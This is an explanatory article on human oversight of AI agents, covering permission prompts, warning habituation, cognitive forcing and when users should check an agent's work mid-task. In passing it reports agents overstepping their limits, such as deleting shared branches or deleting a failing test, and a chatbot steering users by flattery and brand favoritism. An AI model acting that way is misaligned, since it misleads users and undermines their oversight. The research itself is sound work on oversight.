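Researchers would have to count checks separately for right and wrong results to find out whether a display works this way. By that measure, the step scores in the medical experiment look promising, because people searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong. Their final answers were no more accurate, though, possibly because the questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong. A display therefore has to help people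 carry out a check as well as prompt them to make one.

In the puzzle study, the plain description gave no estimate of confidence, but it reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, because people could compare the piece the AI described with the one they had asked for. The equivalent for the office printer is a message that says "Ordered one black cartridge, arriving Monday" instead of "Done". A user who needed the cartridge by Friday would see the problem at once, even if the agent's confidence estimate was 97%.

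## Permission prompts that users approve by habit

Users can ignore a confidence display, but a permission prompt stops the agent until they answer it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default mode required approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user could allow the command, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again" for similar commands.

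At a permission prompt, users can only predict what the command will do and judge whether the task calls for it, whereas they can run a finished result, read it or compare it with the request. Refusing a command can prevent damage that no later check could undo, such as the loss of a database. But carefully approving every command doesn't show that the result is right, because an agent can write a billing function that ignores refunds without running any dangerous commands.

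The prediction can also be hard to make. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

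Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. The table shows four imaginary reviewers, each given 1,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
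| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Careful, and refuses 20 harmless commands as a matter of taste | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random without reading | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops almost none. Telling them apart requires a separate count of refused dangerous commands.

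Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python program. About 62% had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. These people chose to stop reviewing commands, which is different from approving them by habit, but in both cases the commands go unread.

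Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeated the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, skimming the other requests could be appropriate.

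### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

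Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, so the 5% figure may be barely above the rate at which people refuse commands for any reason.

The experiment counted refusals, so it can't show why the other 910 testers approved. Some probably didn't read the prompt. Others may have read it and decided that a test environment had nothing worth protecting. Older research on browser warnings suggests that this second group could be large. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.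 In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers working on their own code might therefore stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Real dangerous commands may also be harder to recognize than the one in the experiment, because they can look like part of the task. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

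The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous prompt late or whether it randomized when the prompt appeared. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster than others from the start. They may also have been tired, or working on tasks that produced unusually many routine commands.

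Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment while arguing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, should replace prompts by default. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Eighteen prompts in plain language

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. They approved or refused each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Participants refused 59.6% of the unrequested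 actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

The settings differ too much to credit the wording alone. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved, but there were only 18 prompts and the participants had nothing else to do. More than a third of the prompts were for actions nobody had requested, so refusing was often the right answer. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but did little harm. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

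Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Yan can't say why they approved more, partly because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Counting the actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yet they felt no less in control, so users' sense of control is a poor measure of how well a prompt protects them.

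### Habituation to browser and app warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns of a related fatigue that leads people to ignore warnings or grant too much access. Both problems predate AI agents. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in everyday browsing. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings shown when the browser could not confirm a site's identity from its certificate. They clicked through most often and fastest when the warning was for the most common certificate problem.

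| Problem with the certificate | Share of these warnings | Clicked through | Typical time to click through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by an unknown authority | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Issued for a different site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with warning fatigue. It also fits a more charitable explanation, that users had learned that the most common warning usually came from a badly configured site rather than an attacker. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and users clicked through only 9% to 23% of them, so people evidently can heed warnings that are usually right. A prompt before every shell command is more like the certificate warning, because it appears constantly and the command is nearly always harmless.

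Requiring more clicks did little to stop users from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome users dismissed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Adding an "Are you sure?" after a permission prompt would probably do no more to stop users from approving by habit.

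Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues also changed a familiar prompt, before Anthropic did. *Your Attention Please* tested designs that draw the eye to the important text in a dialog or briefly block the risky choice. In one of its experiments, people answered the same dialog repeatedly before its content changed, and only 14% recognized the change immediately. The follow-up, *Harder to Ignore*, found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed at once to about a third. The 14% is close to Anthropic's 13.6% only by coincidence, because the first is the share of people who noticed a change and the second is the share who refused a command.

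The best evidence that a design can resist habituation comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 paper in which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report a three-week field experiment. They asked people to install and review three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Participants were to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and they first had to pass a quiz on these rules. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the same warning design every time or a design that kept changing among 16 versions, half of them animated.

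Among the 102 people in the analysis, both groups at first refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the changing design refused 76%. Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, while Anthropic says that developers using Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions in response to prompts. Refusals also recovered somewhat after a break of a day or more, so users may pay more attention to the first prompts of the morning than to the last ones of the evening before.

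No one who installed a risky app was harmed, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet refusals fell much less in the group that saw the changing design. The warning's appearance therefore mattered, though false alarms may still explain part of the decline. A new color or animation also wouldn't help a user who reads `python3 setup.py` attentively but can't tell what the script does.

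### Why users might reject more plans than commands

Anthropic measured how often users rejected plans and commands, but not why. It describes the difference in rejection rates as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. There are good reasons to think so, but they are all conjecture.

A plan gives the user more to judge than a command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Someone who can't read shell commands can still see that a plan includes redesigning a page they wanted left alone. Plans also appear less often than commands, so users have less chance to get into the habit of approving them.

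Rejecting a plan may also achieve more than refusing a single command, which doesn't necessarily change the agent's approach. When the agent proposes a plan, it has done little work, and the user can ask for a different approach. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

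But the gap could arise without any extra scrutiny, because a plan combines many steps. Suppose users object to any single step 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse commands, and reject a plan if they object to even one step. If objections were independent, they would reject 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, of 16-step plans. Real objections aren't independent, and many plans are shorter, so this doesn't fully explain the 39% figure, but it does mean that 39% and 3% aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

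The 39% has the same weakness as the 97%, since it doesn't show whether users rejected the bad plans. Researchers could test this by repeating the tester experiment with one clearly harmful step inserted into a plan and counting how many people object to it. Even if users did reject bad plans, a good plan would not guarantee good work, although some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed it did.

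### A prompt at the end of a task

None of these experiments tested a prompt that asks users to accept finished work, so applying their results to one is extrapolation. "Accept changes?" appears once per task instead of once per command, which should slow habituation. But it appears just when users want to be done, and if it looks the same every time and the work is usually fine, they will have little reason to keep reading it.

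Whether frequent prompts are worth the time depends heavily on how many errors users stop. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do serious damage and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. Users who stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands answer about 7,350 prompts for each one they stop, which takes a little over ten hours. At 5%, it takes 20,000 prompts and nearly 28 hours. Spending that long may be worthwhile to save a company's database, but not to save a file that takes an hour to recreate. If the program skipped nine in ten of the prompts for harmless commands and none for dangerous ones, the ten hours would shrink to about one, even if users were no more attentive. But a program that misjudges which commands are harmless will also skip prompts for some dangerous ones.

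At the end of a task, the agent could likewise accept routine changes without asking and save the prompt for a decision only the user can make. In the session where the coding agent deleted a failing test, the agent could ask only whether the program still needs the behavior the test checked. Like a plan, this question has the advantage of being in plain language and about what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts also show whether an action is reversible and how to undo it, which would help users decide how long to spend on the answer.

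Users can still answer "yes" by reflex to a specific question, so some designs require a reasoned answer before they can continue. Some decisions need to be confirmed partway through the task, because by the end the agent has already built on any mistake. Designers of either kind of prompt could measure attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless test case with a known right answer. They would also need to record how many sound results users reject, because users who reject everything would pass that test too.

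## Questions that users must answer before they accept

A user can click "Accept changes?" without having read any of the changes. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making the user think about the result, or answer a question about it, before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt a quick first judgment with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a rule that they must exclude another diagnosis. Designers of AI tools have used four main forms:

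- **Deciding first.** The user gives an answer, then sees the AI's and may change their own.
- **Waiting.** The AI's answer appears after a delay, which gives the user time to form a view.
- **Asking.** The AI's answer stays hidden until the user requests it.
- **Naming an assumption or a possible failure.** The user sees the output, but has to say what it takes for granted or what would happen if part of it went wrong.

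### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three forms in *To Trust or to Think*. They knew of no earlier design intended to reduce overreliance on AI that had been shown to do so. Participants saw photos of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavor. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

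Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in one version with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The rest decided first, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two designs chosen at random from these six and three others that the article doesn't report. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

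| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

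Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged, which suggests that people rejected some good advice. Judging from the averages, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right. That difference is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about one time in five, because the loss from rejecting good advice then outweighs the gain from catching errors. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an AI that reliable if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

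Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between deciding first, waiting and asking, so the experiment can't tell a designer which to choose.

On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but either of these last two differences could be due to chance. There was a clearer pattern across individual ratings, where the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show how people would feel about these designs after a month of work.

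### Who benefits from having to think

Need for cognition is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. In the half who enjoyed thinking more, forcing reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance.

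The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient to remove rose by 21 percentage points in one half of the participants and 17 in the other. The halves differed more in the share who also found the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But the researchers analysed each half separately, and a clear effect in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

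People who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while others rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter prompts for people who enjoy thinking less, who might gain more from them and would not mind. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, as a reason to adapt an AI's support to each user.

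None of the three forms fits the end of an agent's task very well. Making users decide first would mean making them do the task they wanted to avoid. Making them wait adds little, because the agent has already taken minutes or hours, which they spent on something else. Showing the result only on request also adds little, because they have already asked for it. Asking them a question about the finished work is more practical.

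### Two questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind in an experiment. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States to do five writing tasks, the first a warm-up. In each task, an AI produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, rated its readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI.

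Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. In one task, the AI had to report on user reviews of a productivity app. Many reviewers complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing, but one step of the plan was to emphasize the positives, and the draft described a well-liked app. In another, the AI summarized a council meeting for the mayor, and the plan had no step for the follow-up actions that the task required. The third plan, for a news summary, included irrelevant steps.

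The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups:

| Group | People | What they had to do before the second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Open at least one step of the plan and say what it assumed, by choosing from two options or writing their own |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if questions |
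| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |

No answer counted as wrong, but the options could still be a strong hint. Users who opened the flawed step in the app task had to consider whether "highlighting positives maintains team confidence" or whether a balanced view would be more persuasive. Users who opened only a different step never saw that hint. In the council task, the error was a missing step, which users could not select, so neither question could point directly to it.

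Overreliance here meant accepting work that contained a planted error. It was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, the only two groups that clearly differed. The published effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective design, but in this comparison neither question differed clearly from clicking "Proceed", so the result doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

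A second analysis adds to the doubt. The main comparison treats each person's answers as if they came from different people, so the researchers also fitted a model that allows for repeated answers and for differences between people. In the appendix, this model estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% in the control group and 58% with the what-if question, the reverse of the order in the main results. It also reverses the order of the tasks, with higher accuracy on flawed drafts than on sound ones. Most likely, someone coded right answers as wrong ones in the model. In that case the assumptions question would come out ahead of the control group, but the appendix gives two very different p-values for that comparison (.002 and .33). Until the researchers resolve these discrepancies, the assumptions question's benefit over no question remains unproven.

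The study measured trust only indirectly, by counting how often people changed their readiness rating after the questions. People in the assumptions group changed their ratings most often, but the difference from the control group was no longer clear after adjustment for individual differences. The count includes changes in either direction, so a person who became more satisfied with a flawed draft counts the same as one who became suspicious.

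Overall workload did not differ measurably between the groups. People found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, so a designer who chose a prompt by asking users which one helped would probably have picked the pair, even though it did not clearly reduce overreliance.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions can lead to checking. Several participants had concentrated on the draft and paid little attention to the plan or the source material until the questions prompted them to go back to both. One had skimmed the app report without knowing where to begin. While looking for an assumption, this participant noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information nobody had given it. Another participant, however, found the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful" because the AI's reasoning was already clear, and a third said of the what-if question,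 "it interrupted my thought process."

### When the required answer adds nothing

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues separated a warning from the demand for a reply. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. One group had no protection. Another got a warning in the browser when a second AI detected manipulation. A third got the warning and had to write a response to it. (Two more groups received a briefing beforehand, which did not clearly help.)

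Participants followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time with no protection, 53.7% with the warning alone and 63.0% with the warning and a required written response. Only the warning alone clearly reduced how often they followed it. With 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a response made the warning less effective. Designers still have a reason to test the warning alone first, since it takes users less effort.

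Poonsiriwong and colleagues also summarize a less encouraging result from a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to the summary, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only when the user can see evidence of the mistake. A user who looks carefully at a photo of a meal can see the rice that the AI missed, but a single case description may contain no evidence that an AI treats one group of patients more harshly than another.

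Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on a similar problem. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased, and nobody had to answer an extra question. For an agent, this would mean writing "The order page gives Monday as the delivery date" and leaving out "Ready to accept".

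Forcing may even worsen automation bias. *Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found this effect, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

A subtler way to make users think is to give them a partial explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this approach. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

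Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions on these tasks compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the results. This makes sense if the full explanation is easy to check. Someone who can see every link in a suggested path may only have to add up a few numbers, whereas someone who sees half the links has to find the rest first.

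*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations that made checking easier reduced overreliance without any forcing. Designers should probably try making the check easier before making users work harder.

### Planted errors as a form of friction

Designers can also plant errors to keep users attentive. In airport baggage screening, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they noticed. An agent could similarly add a known defect to an occasional result and reveal it after the user accepts or rejects the work. Ghosh, Poonsiriwong and their colleagues planted errors only to measure what people noticed, so their experiments don't show whether planting errors makes people more careful. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent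 defects after feedback, but the study had no comparison group.

Planting errors to get users to check an agent's work is worthwhile only if finding the real errors saves more time than the checks take, because finding a planted error saves nothing. Suppose 2% of the agent's results are wrong and a two-minute check finds half of the errors. Checking 100 results then takes 200 minutes and finds one real error on average. If finding that error saves an hour, users lose 140 minutes by checking everything. If it saves ten hours, they gain 400 minutes, and the checks are well worth encouraging.

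Planted errors would also show a team what share of errors its members catch, but the estimate takes a while to become useful. If one result in 20 contains a planted error, a user has to review 400 results to see 20 planted errors. If the user catches ten, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A team would get a useful estimate sooner by pooling its members' counts.

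A defect planted in a billing program can hurt people if the agent fails to remove it, whereas a picture of a weapon on an airport screener's display can't. The defects also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because users who get used to finding planted spelling errors may become very good at finding those but still miss other kinds of errors.

### A prompt for the refund error

In the billing task from *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code ignored refunds, and only a test with a refund could reveal it. A prompt at the end of the task could supply that test and leave the user to say what the right answer is:

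> The tests cover charges and cancellations. No test covers refunds.
>
> A member has a $50 charge and a $50 refund. What should the total be? $ ____
>
> [Run this case]  [Skip and leave refunds marked "not tested"]

The user types 0. An ordinary program, not the language model, then runs the function on this case and displays "You expected $0. The function returned $50." The agent's total stays hidden until the user has answered, because people tend to stick close to a figure they have already seen. This is a small version of deciding first, since the user works out one case instead of the whole task.

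An expected result has an advantage over the questions in the planning experiment because a number can differ from the program's output. A user asked what would happen if the refund step failed could correctly answer that members would pay too much, whether or not the code handled refunds.

No experiment has tested this prompt as a whole. Some of its features have partial support:

| Feature | Evidence | What nobody has shown |
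|---|---|---|
| Names the gap | A specific warning changed decisions in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues | That programmers who read "No test covers refunds" fix more defects |
| Asks before showing the agent's result | Deciding first was one of three forms that together reduced overreliance for Buçinca and colleagues | That it works by itself, or on an agent's finished work |
| Asks about one specific point | The assumptions question beat the what-if question for Ghosh and colleagues | That a question about an expected result beats no question |
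| Runs the case for the user | Explanations helped when they made checking easier, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* | That users run the case and understand the mismatch |
| Lets the user skip | None | Whether people skip only when the stakes are low |

The prompt should be quick to answer. If answering takes 20 seconds and exposes 90% of the defects in the requirement the prompt names, and each defect found saves an hour, then answering saves time on average whenever the chance that the requirement is broken exceeds 0.6%. For a two-minute check that finds half of all errors, the chance of an error would have to exceed 6.7%. These figures are invented, but any prompt that makes a check both shorter and better at finding defects lowers the threshold.

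Requiring an answer before users accept could still fail in several ways. The agent might ask about refunds when the defect is in cancellations, and a matching answer would then reassure the user without testing the defective part. Users might misunderstand their own billing rules and enter $50, which would match the faulty output. If the same box appears after every task, they will probably learn to click "Skip", as people do with other repeated prompts. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective forcing designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For an agent, those would be untested requirements whose failure would cause serious harm.

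A trial would need three groups of programmers with the same code, some of it correct. One group would see "Passed", a second would also see the line about refunds, and a third would see the line and have to enter the expected total. The second group is needed because, in the chatbot experiment, the plain warning did at least as well as the one that required a response. If the line about refunds alone leads to as many repairs as the full prompt, the question only takes up the programmers' time.

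For the printer cartridge, the corresponding question is "Which printer is in the office?" The user can answer it in a few seconds, and a program can compare the answer with the shop's list of compatible models. The question would be more useful before the agent places the order than after.

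## Checks during the task instead of only at the end

It works better to ask about the office printer before placing the order, because nothing depends on the answer yet. In a longer task, a lot of later work can depend on one early mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project and got the reply that there was no project there.

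A user who looks only at the finished result has to notice the problem, trace it back to step 2, explain it to the agent and wait while the agent repeats most of the work. If the user had checked after step 5 and noticed the wrong folder, the agent would have had to redo four steps instead of 22.

### How errors add up

If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 95% of the time, the first five steps all succeed 77% of the time (0.95^5), and all ten succeed only 60% of the time (0.95^10). This kind of calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects its own mistakes (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). Under these assumptions, a small gain in accuracy lets an agent complete many more steps before making an error. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 13 steps without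 an error, and one that gets 99% right has an even chance of completing about 69.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In practice, errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used records in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repairs and 5.3% of the time in other command-line tasks. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of that jump may come from hard tasks, where an agent gets many steps wrong anyway, but the pattern fits the website story, in which one wrong belief spoiled everything after it.

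In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. In the 1,184 failed runs, which came from models released in 2025, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27, and its first visible sign appeared around step 16. The end of a run is also a poor place to look for an early mistake. In 84.1% of the failed runs whose last step Rahman and colleagues examined on its own, that step looked correct.

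### What eight users did when an agent went wrong

*When Should Users Check?* began with eight people who each gave existing agents five tasks, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

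Most attempts followed the same pattern:

1. **Confirmation.** The user compares the final screen with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis.** If something is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correction.** The user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redoing.** The agent repeats the work from that step onward.

Participants reached confirmation in all 40 attempts, diagnosis in 35 and correction in 33. A frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's log and the screen. In a hotel booking, the log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. In five attempts, participants failed to identify an existing error. Three of these were in a cooking game, where participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct it later.

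One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to look. The researchers therefore asked when the agent should stop and call the user.

### A model that chooses when to check

The researchers' model places checks so that the whole task takes as little time as possible on average. Its inputs can differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if every step has the same values:

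- a is the chance that the agent gets a step right
- C is the time the user takes to confirm the work at a check
- D is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- F is the time to explain a correction
- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i of an N-step task, and the next check comes after step j. The expected remaining time, leaving out the agent's first pass through the steps, is

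T(i, j) = C + a^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ a^(m−i−1) × (1 − a) × W(m)

W(m) = (m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)

The first term is the check itself. The second covers the case where every step since the last check is right, so the task continues from step j. The sum runs over every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. W(m) is the time needed if the first error is at step m, which includes inspecting the steps up to m, explaining the correction, redoing steps m to j, and continuing from the last correct step. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks, and V(N) = 0. The program works backward from the end of the task to find V(0), the shortest expected time for the whole task, and the checks that achieve it.

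For example, a task might have ten steps, with a = 95%, C = 10 seconds, D = 3 seconds and R = 20 seconds. The user makes an average of 10 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.53 corrections wherever the checks are, so F can be left out of the comparison. With a single check at the end, an error in step 1 means redoing ten steps and an error in step 10 means redoing one, for an average of 5.5 steps. With another check after step 5, the average is three.

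| Expected time | One check at the end | One halfway and one at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 15.3 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| Diagnosing | 7.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Redoing | 57.9 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
| Total | 80.7 seconds | 61.3 seconds |

The halfway check takes ten seconds and saves about 29. If the agent got 99% of steps right, the check would save only about six seconds and would no longer be worth making. In a simulated 16-step task, the researchers' model likewise placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one, at the end, when it was 99%.

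Designers probably don't need to place the checks precisely. In further simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks.

A bigger weakness is that the model assumes users notice every error when they check. Five of the 40 attempts in the researchers' own interviews suggest that they don't. The model finds the quickest route to a correct result under that assumption, so it can't show whether more checks help users find more errors.

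### Faster work, but no count of errors found

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did every task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checks. The two attempts had different content but an error in the same place. A seventh attempt contained no error.

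| | Change in average time with the model's checks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% (36 seconds) |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Cooking game | −15.6% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred checks during the task, and seven preferred a single check at the end. About 81% agreed that the additional checks reduced errors, but the study does not report how many errors participants found or missed with either schedule.

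The comparison covers only the six attempts with an error. When the agent makes no mistakes, extra checks only add time. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, so the average saving across all tasks would be smaller than 13.5%.

Most of the time saved was also the agent's working time. The published percentages imply that this fell by about 48 seconds per task, while the time participants spent confirming and diagnosing rose by about 12 seconds. The agent's saving is uncertain, because seven attempts of around four minutes each would take nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers may have calculated some of the waiting time instead of having participants wait.

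### Checking the plan before any code exists

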